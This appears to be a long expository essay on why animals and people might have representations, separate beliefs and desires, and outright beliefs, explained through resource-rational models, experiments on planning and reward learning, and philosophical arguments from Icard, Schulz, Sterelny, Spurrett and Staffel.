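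Icard suggests that a signal with two values, fly or no fly, is enough for an animal with so few things to do. This is slightly too simple, because the frog also has to strike in the right direction. Lettvin and colleagues found that each kind of fibre ends in a layer of the brain that maps the retina, so the frog keeps the fly's position while discarding the background and the lighting.

The detector itself requires machinery, including some of the about three million connecting neurons in the frog's retina. But the frog can sort the patterns once and use the result for any number of purposes. Grice's inner states reduced the number of laws a theorist needed to describe Toby, whereas the frog's detector reduces the amount of nerve tissue the animal needs.

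Representation also reduces the experience needed to learn, which Icard treats as another resource. A frog that learned each of its 10,000 pathways separately would have to meet flies in all 10,000 circumstances, whereas a frog with a detector could learn in one of them that striking gets it food, and would then strike in all of them. Icard thinks representation probably evolved largely because it makes learning more robust.

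The detector still needs data. Lettvin and colleagues describe the way the frog's visual system analyses a scene as "genetically built in", so the data came from which of the frog's ancestors ate and which starved. An animal that inherits its categories also inherits any errors in them, which is why a frog can starve when surrounded by flies that aren't moving.

### Schulz's efficiency argument

*Efficient Cognition* (2018), by the philosopher Armin Schulz, makes the most sustained case that representation evolved because it saves cognitive resources. Schulz contrasts organisms whose perceptions directly trigger their behaviour with organisms that use representations to make decisions. As Drayson's review of the book (2018) explains, earlier philosophers such as Godfrey-Smith and Sterelny had emphasised the complexity of the environment, and Schulz thinks they overlooked efficiency. He defines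 representations as physically real inner states that we can assess for truth or accuracy, so the two-state machine would not qualify merely by having two states.

Schulz argues that representational decision making also makes it easier to adjust when the environment changes. Suppose a bird has fifty reflexes that make it eat red berries in fifty different situations. If the berries become poisonous, it has to lose all fifty reflexes, whereas a bird that eats the berries because it represents them as food has to change only that representation.

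In a post on *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz accepts that using representations to decide has cognitive disadvantages, including that it tends to be slower than a reflex. Suppose that maintaining one reflex takes 1 unit of resources, maintaining a representational system takes 60, and the system's slower reactions lose the animal the equivalent of another 20. The system is then worth having only if it replaces more than 80 reflexes. Schulz therefore claims only that representation is more efficient "under certain conditions". An animal can also use both methods, for example by dodging a hawk by reflex and using representations to decide where to feed.

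The argument for representational decision making is weaker when the comparison is with an animal that has detectors like the frog's. Such an animal could map all fifty sights of a berry to one signal that triggered eating directly, so it too would have only one connection to change. Representational decision making has a clearer advantage when the same information guides several kinds of behaviour, such as when the bird also feeds berries to its chicks and stores them for winter.

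### Which distinctions to drop

The frog's detector ignores the background because the background makes no difference to what the frog should do. In a model called policy compression, an agent ignores such distinctions simply because it gets as much reward as it can from a limited amount of information. The cost is the measure I(S; A) introduced earlier, the information that an agent's actions carry about the state it is in. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, set a limit on this information, and Icard subtracts a price for it. In both cases the best strategy has the form

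P(a | s) ∝ P(a) · exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here P(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the expected reward for doing so, and P(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled so that the probabilities in each state add up to one. The number β is higher when using information about the state takes fewer resources. If β is close to zero, the agent takes each action about as often in one state as in any other. As β grows, the agent comes to take the best action for its state almost every time.

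One of Lai and Gershman's illustrations has three states and three actions. Suppose the states are three equally common pictures and the actions are three keys. The left key earns a reward of 1 for the first two pictures, the middle key earns 1 for the third, and the right key never earns anything. Telling all three pictures apart would take 1.58 bits, but an agent can respond perfectly with 0.92 bits because it doesn't need to distinguish the first picture from the second. If each bit subtracts 0.5 from the reward, the results per picture are as follows.

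| Way of responding | Reward | Bits used | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Always press the right key for the picture | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Follow the formula | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

An agent that follows the formula presses left 93% of the time for each of the first two pictures and 47% of the time for the third. If the penalty per bit of information is at least one reward, the agent should always press left. However small the penalty becomes, the agent should never treat the first two pictures differently. The optimisation produces this grouping without anyone specifying it.

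Lai and Gershman tested the model on 200 people, who learned by trial and error which keys were rewarded for which pictures. In one condition, one key was always rewarded for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that was always rewarded. For those two pictures, people preferred the shared key by about a third of a standard deviation, although someone who learned about each picture separately would have no reason to prefer either key. In another condition, one key was best for two of the three pictures. When people had one second to respond instead of two, they more often pressed that key for the third picture, where it was a mistake. The other mistakes that Lai and Gershman measured did not become significantly more common.

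A habit of repeating one's most frequent response could produce the same pattern, and the term P(a) in the formula amounts to this habit. The experiments therefore support the formula better than they support the idea that people are saving information. The formula also doesn't specify what happens inside the agent. One agent might have an inner state for "either of the first two pictures", while another might have two separate reflexes that lead to the same key. Both would use the same number of bits by this measure, so we still need the argument about machinery to explain why an agent would have the inner state.

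### Working on a simpler version of the task

An agent can group actions as well as observations. Icard's example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and, in this version, four rings of different sizes. The rings start on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move them all to peg C, one at a time, without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. Each ring can be on any peg, and size determines the order on each peg, so there are 3⁴ = 81 configurations. A full strategy specifies a move for each.

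A solver can also use a single rule for the whole puzzle. To move a stack to another peg, it moves everything except the largest ring to the spare peg, moves the largest ring, and then moves the rest on top of it. Moving the smaller stack is the same kind of job, so the same rule applies to it, and so on down to a single ring. One ring takes 1 move, two take 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, three take 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, and four take 7 + 1 + 7 = 15. With ten rings there are 59,049 configurations, but the rule stays the same length, and the solver has to keep track of at most ten unfinished jobs.

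The rule saves effort because the solver can treat "move three rings from A to B" as one action and ignore the seven moves it contains. But another method also solves the four-ring puzzle in 15 moves. The solver moves the smallest ring to the next peg in the cycle A, B, C, A, then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that ring, and repeats. A solver who can see the pegs never has to think about a stack and has to remember only which kind of move comes next, which takes two internal states. Breaking a task into smaller jobs is therefore a good way to save memory, but not the only way, even for this puzzle. Its main advantage is that it also works for other tasks, such as packing for a holiday.

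More generally, Icard describes an agent that faces one task but plans as if it faced a simpler one. The simpler version may leave out details, which philosophers of science call abstraction, or misrepresent them, which they call idealisation. A road map that omits footpaths is an abstraction, and one that draws a winding road as a straight line is an idealisation.

### How people simplify a maze

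Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people simplify a task as a resource-rational agent would. Participants moved a dot through a maze. In the model, a person plans with only some of the maze's obstacles in mind, then follows the plan in the real maze. The value of a simplified maze is the utility of following that plan, minus 1 for each obstacle included. Each step towards the goal also reduces this value by 1, so including an obstacle is worthwhile only if it saves more than one step on average. A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 simplified versions, and the model calculates the value of each.

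In the main experiment, 161 people each went through twelve mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, awareness of an obstacle was about 0.13 higher for each standard deviation increase in the model's probability of including it.

Another experiment tested whether people were just remembering the obstacles they passed, using mazes in which some obstacles far from the best route still affected it. The 78 people who took a memory test on these mazes were again more likely to remember the obstacles that the model included. The researchers also tested 88 people who looked at the same patterns without planning a route, and 80 people who followed a trail of markers along someone else's route. After the researchers accounted for what both groups remembered, the model still helped to predict what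 the planners remembered.

Later work has found that people depart from the ideal in systematic ways. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed data from two of these experiments and ran a new one with eye tracking. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of the ones closest to it, even after accounting for the original model's predictions. A new model, which averages the original predictions over obstacles within three squares of one another, fitted all three datasets better. The original model assumes that every obstacle takes the same effort to represent, but if attention spreads to whatever is nearby, ignoring an obstacle beside an important one may take more effort than noticing it. People finished mazes faster when their awareness departed further from the original model's ideal.

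The original model also omits the work of choosing the simplification. To find the best of 128 versions by its method, a person would have to plan with each one and check each plan against the full maze, which takes far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles. Ho and colleagues do not claim that people do this, and leave open how people find a good simplification. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes less work. A person starts with almost no obstacles in mind and imagines following a route. When the imagined route is about to hit an obstacle, the person adds that obstacle and plans again, and may forget obstacles that have not mattered for a while.

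Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 40 randomly generated mazes, subtracting penalties for planning and for keeping obstacles in mind. Their method did best under most combinations of penalties. The original model did best only when there was no penalty for planning and a small one for keeping obstacles in mind. Planning with every obstacle did best when the penalty for planning was large and the one for keeping obstacles in mind was small.

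The new method also predicts people's behaviour better. In two of the original experiments, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them. The correlation between the obstacles people looked at and the ones the model included was 0.88 and 0.95 for the new method, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the original model. The two models made very similar predictions about memory, so Chen and colleagues designed a task for which the predictions would differ. People predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. Some obstacles were in the ball's path but didn't affect which bucket it landed in. The original model leaves these out, but someone who imagines the ball falling will come across them, and people tended to remember them. Across all the obstacles tested, memory correlated at 0.84 with the new method's predictions and −0.65 with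 the original model's.

Both of these tasks suit the new method, because the whole scene is usually visible and obstacles matter only when something is about to touch them. People planning a journey from memory cannot look for obstacles, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these people may combine the method with simplifications they have already learned.

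## Why keep beliefs and desires apart

Someone who has a simplified maze in mind can use it to reach any exit, but the frog's fly signal, which both indicates a fly and prompts a strike, has only one use. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations. They are simple and fast, and a frog that had to work out what to do about each fly might go hungry. So we need to explain why an animal would have separate states representing how things are and what to bring about, and a further process that turns the two into an act.

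### Four marks of a belief-like state

Icard lists four marks of a state that resembles belief. A jay's memory of the acorns it buried beside a wall has all of them. Its function is to track where the acorns are. It persists when the jay is far from the wall. It can draw on several sources, such as what the jay saw while burying the acorns and the fresh digging it notices a week later. It can affect many decisions, including whether to eat there, bury more there, or chase off a squirrel. The frog's signal tracks flies but lacks the other three marks.

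Icard allows that genuine belief may require more than these marks, such as a tendency to combine with other beliefs. They don't settle whether the state is a credence or an outright belief. They even fit a lawyer's acceptance, for the purposes of a trial, that her client is telling the truth.

A state is decoupled if it can persist without current perception. Philosophers disagree about whether a state must be independent of any specific stimulus to count as a representation. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* calls those who require this "chauvinists" and those who do not "liberals". The dispute makes little difference here, because even a liberal, who says that the frog represents flies, has to explain why the jay's memory isn't linked to one sight and one movement.

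### Cues that mislead

Icard's list is inspired by Godfrey-Smith and by Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Godfrey-Smith holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with complexity in its environment, meaning variety that matters to the agent. The philosopher David Spurrett summarises Sterelny's account in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015). The account begins with a "detection system" that links one cue to one response. For example, a cockroach runs when hair cells on its head register a gust of air, because such gusts often come from a striking toad.

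This works well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where simple cues reliably accompany the things that matter to the animal. In a translucent environment, the same cue can accompany several situations. In a hostile one, other organisms benefit from misleading the animal. Some predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that respond.

Cuckoos lay eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and the eggs look similar to the warblers' own. A warbler deciding whether to reject an egg is sensitive to the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether there has been a cuckoo nearby. Sterelny calls this use of several cues robust tracking. He also describes response breadth, the ability to respond to the same thing in more than one way. For example, an animal that has noticed a predator might flee, approach it, or carry on feeding while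 staying alert. An animal with both abilities has states that track the world without having the function of producing any particular behaviour.

Robust tracking alone would not separate belief from desire, because a warbler could combine all its cues into one signal that triggered rejection. Response breadth, the ability to respond to the same information in different ways, makes it useful to keep that information separate from any one response.

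Misleading cues are also a weaker reason for better tracking than they seem. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* argues that, where a tracking state is tightly linked to one behaviour, Sterelny's argument in its general form commits the base-rate fallacy of ignoring how common something is when interpreting a sign of it. Suppose a bird hears a rustle 90% of the time when a hawk is near and 10% of the time when none is, and a hawk is near 1% of the time. Then only one rustle in twelve comes with a hawk. But the bird should still flee from every rustle if being caught is more than twelve times as bad as fleeing, so it may do perfectly well with this unreliable cue. The article finds that Sterelny's argument can succeed where the link to behaviour is looser, given a suitable evolutionary model and notion of reliability.

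In *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2011), Schulz makes a different objection, to Godfrey-Smith and Sterelny's claim that beliefs and desires make an animal flexible in a way that reflexes do not. Schulz argues that an animal with enough reflexes could be just as flexible, as could an agent with a large enough lookup table, so the advantage of beliefs and desires must be efficiency.

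### Does desire need its own explanation?

Sterelny did not think his explanation of belief also worked for desire. The parts of an animal's body have a common interest in its survival, so they gain nothing by deceiving one another, and natural selection should make their signals of need clear and reliable. An animal could then rely on drives such as thirst and hunger, ranked in a fixed order of priority. Sterelny thought that humans, and perhaps a few other species, also have preferences about states of the world. But he doubted that the preferences we ascribe to people correspond even roughly to states inside them.

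Spurrett replies that the body signals its needs less reliably than this. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors for sugar, and how salt receptors respond depends partly on how much sodium the body already contains. Even reliable signals of need would not determine what an animal should do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and a thirsty one may find a predator at the nearest water.

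In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), Spurrett argues that an animal can handle such trade-offs efficiently if it has inner states that represent the expected value of its possible acts. These states are useful only if their benefits to the animal outweigh their drawbacks, and Spurrett says that no organism has a complete and consistent set of them. Because they can rank acts without representing any goal, they are not quite desires in the sense of states that represent something to bring about.

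Icard argues that it also helps to represent goals, because an agent can then change them. A jay that finds the ground by the wall frozen can look for berries instead. An agent can also adopt subgoals that a fixed ranking of hunger, thirst and fear could not include, such as moving the three smaller rings out of the way when solving the Tower of Hanoi.

### Storing 120 responses or 22 positions

Keeping beliefs and desires apart can reduce how much an agent has to store. Suppose a crow uses ten perches and might want to fly to any of twelve places, such as a pond or its nest. It could store the right direction for every combination of perch and destination, which would take 10 × 12 = 120 responses. Or it could store the position of each perch and each destination, which would take 10 + 12 = 22 items, and work out the direction when needed. If its perch is 100 metres east of the nest and the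 pond is 300 metres east of the nest, it should fly east to reach the pond. The stored positions resemble beliefs, and whatever marks one destination as the current goal resembles a desire.

The saving depends heavily on the number of goals.

| Situations | Goals | Items if stored as responses | Items if stored separately | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 120 | 22 | 98 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 13 | 17 |
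| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 | −1 |

A crow that only ever wanted to reach the pond would do slightly better with ten stored directions.

The crow also has to calculate a direction every time it flies. Suppose keeping one item in memory for a day takes 1 unit of resources and each calculation takes 0.5. With twelve goals, separate storage saves 98 units a day, and 196 flights a day would use up this saving. If each calculation took 5 units, 20 flights would be enough.

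If the pond dries up and the crow finds another, it has to change one stored position instead of ten directions, but this advantage disappears if nothing ever moves. The method also depends on the regular structure of space. If the right direction for each combination of perch and destination were arbitrary, the crow could not work it out from the 22 positions.

Schulz makes a similar argument about desire-like representations, which let an organism compute a response instead of looking it up in a table. He expects this to be worthwhile when the right response depends on many different perceptions, is fairly easy to compute and changes often. His example is a great ape choosing which coalition to join. The ape can perceive an offer in many ways, and the best choice changes as members come and go, but it may need to consider little more than its own rank and the size of the coalition.

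In a review of Schulz's book, Drayson questions whether we can compare resource demands in this way. In one example, Schulz reduces sixteen behavioural dispositions to eight, and treats both kinds of organism as storing and considering their dispositions. But an animal with reflexes doesn't consult a list of them, so it is unclear how to weigh the upkeep of a reflex against the effort of an inference. The crow example avoids this problem only because it stipulates a common unit.

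### Storing the value of each act

An agent can also choose well by storing one number, called a Q-value, for each act in each situation. The Q-value estimates how much reward the agent will receive in the long run if it performs that act now. The agent does not need to store how likely each outcome is or how good it would be.

Suppose the crow's Q-value for flying to the bin is 4. It flies there and finds a crust worth 1, and its best next act from the bin has a Q-value of 7. The total is 8, which is 4 more than the crow's estimate. If it corrects a quarter of the error each time, its new Q-value is 5. The rule is

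new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the Q-value of the best action there. The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error, and α is the fraction of that error that the agent corrects. With enough experience, a guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing both end up with a Q-value of about 5, and the agent has no record of the difference.

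Learning of this kind is model-free. A model-based agent stores what its acts lead to and how good the results are, and calculates the value of an act when it has to choose. The two can behave differently when a result becomes better or worse. Suppose the left path leads to berries worth 8 and the right path to seeds worth 5. The agent then eats the same berries elsewhere, and they make it ill. A model-based agent will now take the right path, but a model-free agent will take the left path again because its Q-value for doing so is still 8.

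The successor representation is a compromise between these methods. For each state, the agent stores how many times it expects to visit every other state, and it separately stores how rewarding each state is. Suppose from the start of the left path it expects 0.9 visits to the berries, worth 8, and 0.5 visits to a stream, worth 2. The value of being there is 0.9 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.2. If the berries become worth −10, the value immediately falls to −8. But if a fallen tree blocks the path, the expected visits stay wrong until the agent relearns them. This agent keeps rewards separate from predictions, but its predictions only summarise where its usual behaviour leads.

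In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett calls model-free learning a kind of existence proof that preferences can be useful without beliefs. Q-values rank an agent's acts, but the agent stores no representation of how the world works. Spurrett concludes that preferences could have evolved before beliefs, though he does not claim that they did. Sea slugs, for example, can do some reinforcement learning, but researchers have not found behaviour in them that requires decoupled representations. Spurrett also warns that some model-free programs get a lot of help from their designers. A program that learns chess usually receives the position of every piece, so it never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight.

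An agent can use Q-values to choose well without separate beliefs and desires, but having many goals is still a problem. If the crow's twelve destinations are rewarding at different times, the crow needs either a separate set of Q-values for each destination or a state that includes its current goal. Either way, the number of stored values again grows with the number of situations multiplied by the number of goals.

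### Desires as predictions

The theory of active inference represents preferences as probabilities. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) explains that the agent has a preferred distribution over observations, and that the utility of an observation is the natural logarithm of its preferred probability. Suppose a lizard's preferred distribution gives 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold. The utilities are then −0.11 and −2.30. If moving into the sun gives it an 80% chance of being warm, the expected utility of moving is −0.54. If staying put gives it a 30% chance, the expected utility is −1.64, so the lizard should move.

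Gershman's *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) points out that equating utility with probability seems odd, because probable events can have low utility. Someone born into poverty may be likely to lack basic goods, but that does not make lacking them desirable. According to the free energy principle, evolution has given us the belief that low-utility states are improbable, since ancestors who spent a lot of time in them were less likely to reproduce.

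The lizard still needs two sets of probabilities, one for what it predicts will happen if it moves or stays and one for what it prefers. If its preferences changed whenever its predictions did, a lizard that expected to be cold would come to prefer being cold. Active inference therefore gives belief and desire the same format but keeps their functions separate. However, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that theories that explain the mind entirely by the reduction of mismatches between expectation and reality could leave key elements of cognition and behaviour unexplained.

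### Evidence from perception

People often combine several sources of information about the same thing, which Icard counts as one mark of a belief-like state. Suppose a walker judges a slope to be 30 degrees by sight and 36 degrees by the feel of the ground. If the errors are independent, with standard deviations of 2 degrees for sight and 4 for touch, the best estimate weights each judgement by one over the square of its standard deviation. Sight gets 80% of the weight and touch gets 20%, for an estimate of 31.2 degrees. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 1.8 degrees, smaller than that of either sense alone.

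In a 2002 experiment, the psychologists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch, or by both. When the researchers made the visual display noisier, people relied more on touch. Their judgements using both senses were about as precise as the formula predicted from their performance with each sense alone. Icard describes a large body of research with similar results, but notes that scientists still dispute whether the brain explicitly represents probabilities. It might store only an average and a measure of spread, or it might sample possibilities.

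Not all perception fits this pattern. When two objects weigh the same but differ in size, the smaller one feels heavier. People expect larger objects to be heavier, so combining this expectation with the evidence should make the larger one feel heavier. Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues, in *"Anti-Bayesian" updating in cognition and perception*, argue that limited resources do not obviously explain this illusion, because the judgement moves away from what people expect.

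The ridge experiment also provides little evidence about whether beliefs are separate from desires. People had the same task throughout, so a system that used the combined estimate only for that task would have done equally well. To test for separation, experimenters have to change what people want, or what leads to it, and see what else people have to relearn.

### Evidence from the reward system

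The recorded activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain closely matches the prediction error in the rule for Q-values. As Spurrett reports, Schultz, Dayan and Montague found in 1997 that these neurons responded to unexpected signs that a reward was coming, but did not change their activity when an expected reward arrived.

In later work, Schultz's group offered animals a choice between a safe reward and a gamble. When an animal was indifferent between the two, its dopamine neurons responded equally to both, even though the average rewards differed. The signal therefore reflects how much the option is worth to the animal, with the probability of reward already taken into account. Spurrett also describes recordings from brain areas that select eye movements, where activity both predicted where the animal would look and correlated with the expected value of looking there.

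Gershman and Daw argued in 2012 that much of the evidence that the brain represents probabilities and utilities is consistent with a simpler hypothesis, that it represents expected utilities directly. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* (2008) likewise concludes that neurons in the reward system appear to encode expected value. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* (2012) reviews brain-imaging studies that examined reward size and probability individually. But activity that represents expected value increases with both, so a response to each does not show that the brain represents them separately.

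### Evidence from choices

Behaviour gives clearer evidence that people keep beliefs and desires apart. In a 2011 experiment by Daw, Gershman and colleagues, people chose between two symbols on a screen. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. There they chose again and sometimes won money.

Suppose someone chooses symbol A, gets the screen that B usually leads to, and wins there. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a reward, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B leads to that screen more often. People's choices showed a mixture of both patterns. The model-based part requires knowledge of where the symbols lead, separate from the value of getting there, so it is evidence for something like the split between belief and desire. The evidence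 isn't conclusive, because a model-free learner that kept track of more of its history could produce some of the model-based pattern.

In a 2017 experiment, Momennejad and colleagues changed either the rewards at the end of a sequence of states or the connections between the states. People adjusted their choices better when the rewards had changed than when the connections had. A fully model-based agent would adjust equally well to both changes, and a purely model-free one would adjust to neither without further experience of its original choice. The result suggests that people rely partly on something like the successor representation, which keeps values separate from predictions but stores long-run predictions instead of working them out step by step.

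Recent work also suggests that people use similar representations of probability for different purposes. People often distort probabilities in their judgements and choices, for example by giving too much weight to small ones. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) finds that a single model of how people encode and decode probabilities can account for these distortions in both perceptual judgements and risky economic choices. This fits the idea that belief-like states serve many decisions, although separate systems for judgement and choice could also work in the same way.

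Even when people represent both what is likely and what is good, the two affect each other. Icard points to research showing that the possibilities that come to mind when people deliberate tend to be both probable and valuable, which helps someone who has time to consider only a few. But if people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, its value will also affect their judgement of its probability. Using the same process to find options and to judge probability saves resources, but it no longer keeps beliefs fully separate from desires.

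### Belief and desire without separate parts

Some philosophers would say this search for separate parts is unnecessary. On the interpretationist view, which Icard associates with David Lewis, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, we ascribe beliefs and desires to make rational sense of an agent's behaviour as a whole. The ascription can be correct even if the agent has no separate inner state for each belief or desire. If a crow reliably flies to the pond when it needs water, we can say it wants water and believes there is some at the pond, whether it stores 120 directions or 22 positions.

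This view fits how people ordinarily ascribe beliefs, since they do so without examining anyone's brain. After the pond moves, only one of the two crows can redirect all its flights at once. An interpretationist can answer this objection by counting the difference as part of their behaviour. A large enough table could also include the right responses to a moved pond, and a crow that used it would qualify for the same beliefs as the crow with the map. They would differ only in the resources they used.

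The resource argument can therefore be sound even if interpretationism is true. In that case, it would explain how an animal with a small brain can behave in ways that make sense in terms of beliefs and desires, rather than what it is to have them. Sterelny goes further and rejects Dennett's view of belief, because he thinks humans really do have inner states roughly like beliefs.

Another option, from Godfrey-Smith (2005), is to treat everyday psychology as something like a scientific model. A model can be useful even if only some of its parts correspond to parts of the thing it represents. For example, an agent that used the successor representation would have separate states for how good things are, much as the everyday model implies, but nothing in it would correspond to the belief that a particular path leads to the berries.

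## Outright belief as a saving on probabilities

Someone looking at a slope may be 90% confident that it is safe. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence. People also have outright beliefs, such as that the shop is open, which are all-or-nothing. Decision theory does not seem to need outright beliefs, because a person with a credence in every relevant possibility and a utility for every outcome can work out which act is best on average.

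In 1970 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that Frank Ramsey, a founder of the theory of credences, had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief, and he asked to be shown anything of value that was left. Philosophers now call this the Bayesian challenge. Some answer that we need outright belief to hold one another accountable or to give reasons, but a more popular answer is that outright belief saves effort.

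### Over a billion numbers

Someone who is unsure about 30 yes-or-no questions faces 2³⁰ possible combinations of answers, and a complete set of credences gives each combination a probability. The probabilities must add up to one, so the last follows from the others, which leaves 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 numbers to specify. Each further question roughly doubles the total.

She needs far fewer numbers if most of the questions have little to do with one another. If they were all independent, 30 numbers would be enough. If each answer depended directly on at most two earlier ones, she would need at most four numbers per question, or 120 in total. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed networks that use independence this way. Kinney's *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning* describes the puzzle behind a classic paper of Pearl's, which is that people seem to update on evidence with hardly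 any effort, as when they see clouds and become more confident of rain.

Even when a network is small enough to store, calculating probabilities from it can be hard. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Outright belief helps by removing possibilities. If the person takes 20 of her 30 answers as settled, only 1,024 combinations remain. But this saves memory only if she does not also store the original billion numbers in case she changes her mind.

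### What Renzo ignores

Ross and Schroeder (2014), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, illustrate the saving with a man called Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD or pay a $5 fine. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop where he needs it to, and then he will also pay the fine. The Broadway train would therefore cost him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express.

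Renzo has assumed that his ticket will work. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject it and he will have to buy another, the full calculation is slightly different.

| Calculation | Outcomes considered | Broadway train | Express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming the ticket works | 4 | $4.50 | $3.00 |
| Allowing for the scanner | 8 | $4.5002 | $3.0003 |

The extra work does not change the choice. If Renzo also allowed for nine other mishaps, such as a mugging or a delay, he would have to consider 4,096 outcomes, and the shop would close before he finished. Savage had already accepted that people who use decision theory must treat some uncertain consequences as certain.

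Renzo cannot always reason about which possibilities to ignore, because that reasoning would also have to ignore some possibilities, and so on without end. Ross and Schroeder infer that people must be disposed to automatically treat some uncertain things as true. But this disposition would be dangerous if nothing could override it. In another of their examples, Sarah has heard that the sandwich on the right is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter, which would kill her nephew. She can't tell them apart by sight. Her nephew would also eat tuna, though he slightly prefers almond butter.

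Suppose Sarah is 99.9% sure which sandwich is which, almond butter is worth 1 unit more to her nephew than tuna, and his death would be a loss of 1,000,000 units. If she takes what she heard as true, the sandwich on the right is better than tuna by 1 unit. If she allows for a mistake, it is worse by about 999 units, since 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −999. Ignoring the chance of a mistake worked well for Renzo, but it would be a terrible shortcut for Sarah.

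Ross and Schroeder conclude that believing something involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in reasoning, which is overridden when the danger of being wrong is salient. The philosopher Richard Holton defends a related view, that someone who believes something outright no longer treats its falsehood as a live possibility. Ross and Schroeder suggest that beliefs are rational only to the extent that they come from rules that best balance the quality of a person's conclusions against the effort of reaching them. This is the trade-off in Icard's formula, applied to rules for forming beliefs.

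The need to save effort also gives people a reason to keep their beliefs when the stakes change. Stella believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she would not bet her life on it to win a penny. If she gave up the belief whenever someone offered her such a bet, she would have to form it again afterwards. Keeping the belief but not relying on it for the bet takes less effort.

Ross and Schroeder's opponents hold that to believe something is just to have a high enough credence in it to act as if it were true. On that view, the offer of the bet would end Stella's belief, and Renzo would believe that his ticket will work even if he included the scanner in every calculation and so never saved any effort. Brian Weatherson, one of these opponents, used to identify belief with something computed from the outputs of deliberation, but in *Knowledge* (2024) he calls this a mistake and focuses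 on the inputs instead.

*Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition* (Wimmer 2021) also challenges Ross and Schroeder's account. It offers counterexamples to the claim that anyone who believes something must be disposed to treat it as true in reasoning. If the counterexamples work, the resource argument explains why people need the disposition but does not fully explain belief.

### Staffel's puzzle

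The philosopher Julia Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (2019), accepts that outright beliefs save effort but argues that a common account of how people manage them would cancel the saving. In one example, you want to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match, but can't remember where the match is. Your credences are 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles. The chance of rain is 0.7 in New York, 0.9 in Boston and 0.1 in Los Angeles. The full calculation is

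0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772

If you simply believe that the match is in New York or Boston, you can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8, which is close enough for most purposes.

The average is correct only if New York and Boston now have a probability of 0.5 each. To get from 0.48 to 0.5, you set Los Angeles to zero and divide the other two credences by their total, 0.96. Staffel calls this pseudo-conditionalization, because it applies the standard rule for learning from evidence when you haven't learnt anything. This is easy with three cities, but where the match is may also affect who will win, how long your friend's journey will be and many other things, and you would have to adjust all those credences too. In general this is as hard as updating on real evidence, which experiments show people do only approximately. You would also have to do it again whenever you stopped taking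 something for granted.

Several ways of preserving the saving fail. Storing the answer to every adjustment in advance would avoid the calculation but require an enormous amount of memory. Leaving the adjustment to fast, unconscious thinking doesn't solve the problem either, because people were free to use such thinking in the experiments and their answers were still only approximate. Treating pseudo-conditionalization as an ideal that people should aim for also doesn't help. Staffel compares this to a university that provides bicycles so that students can cross the campus faster, and then forbids them to ride faster than walking pace. If outright belief exists to save effort, a rule for managing it can't be right when following the rule takes as much effort as the belief saves. The effort of choosing what to take for granted, and of adjusting everything else, therefore has to be subtracted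 from the effort the belief saves.

Staffel thinks people probably use simpler methods and put up with some inconsistency. You could ignore Los Angeles and leave the other credences at 0.48, which gives 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.768. This happens to be closer to the correct answer than 0.8, because leaving out Los Angeles without adjusting the other credences has the same effect as assuming it never rains there. If the chance of rain in Los Angeles were 0.9, the correct answer would be 0.804, and the adjusted method would be more accurate.

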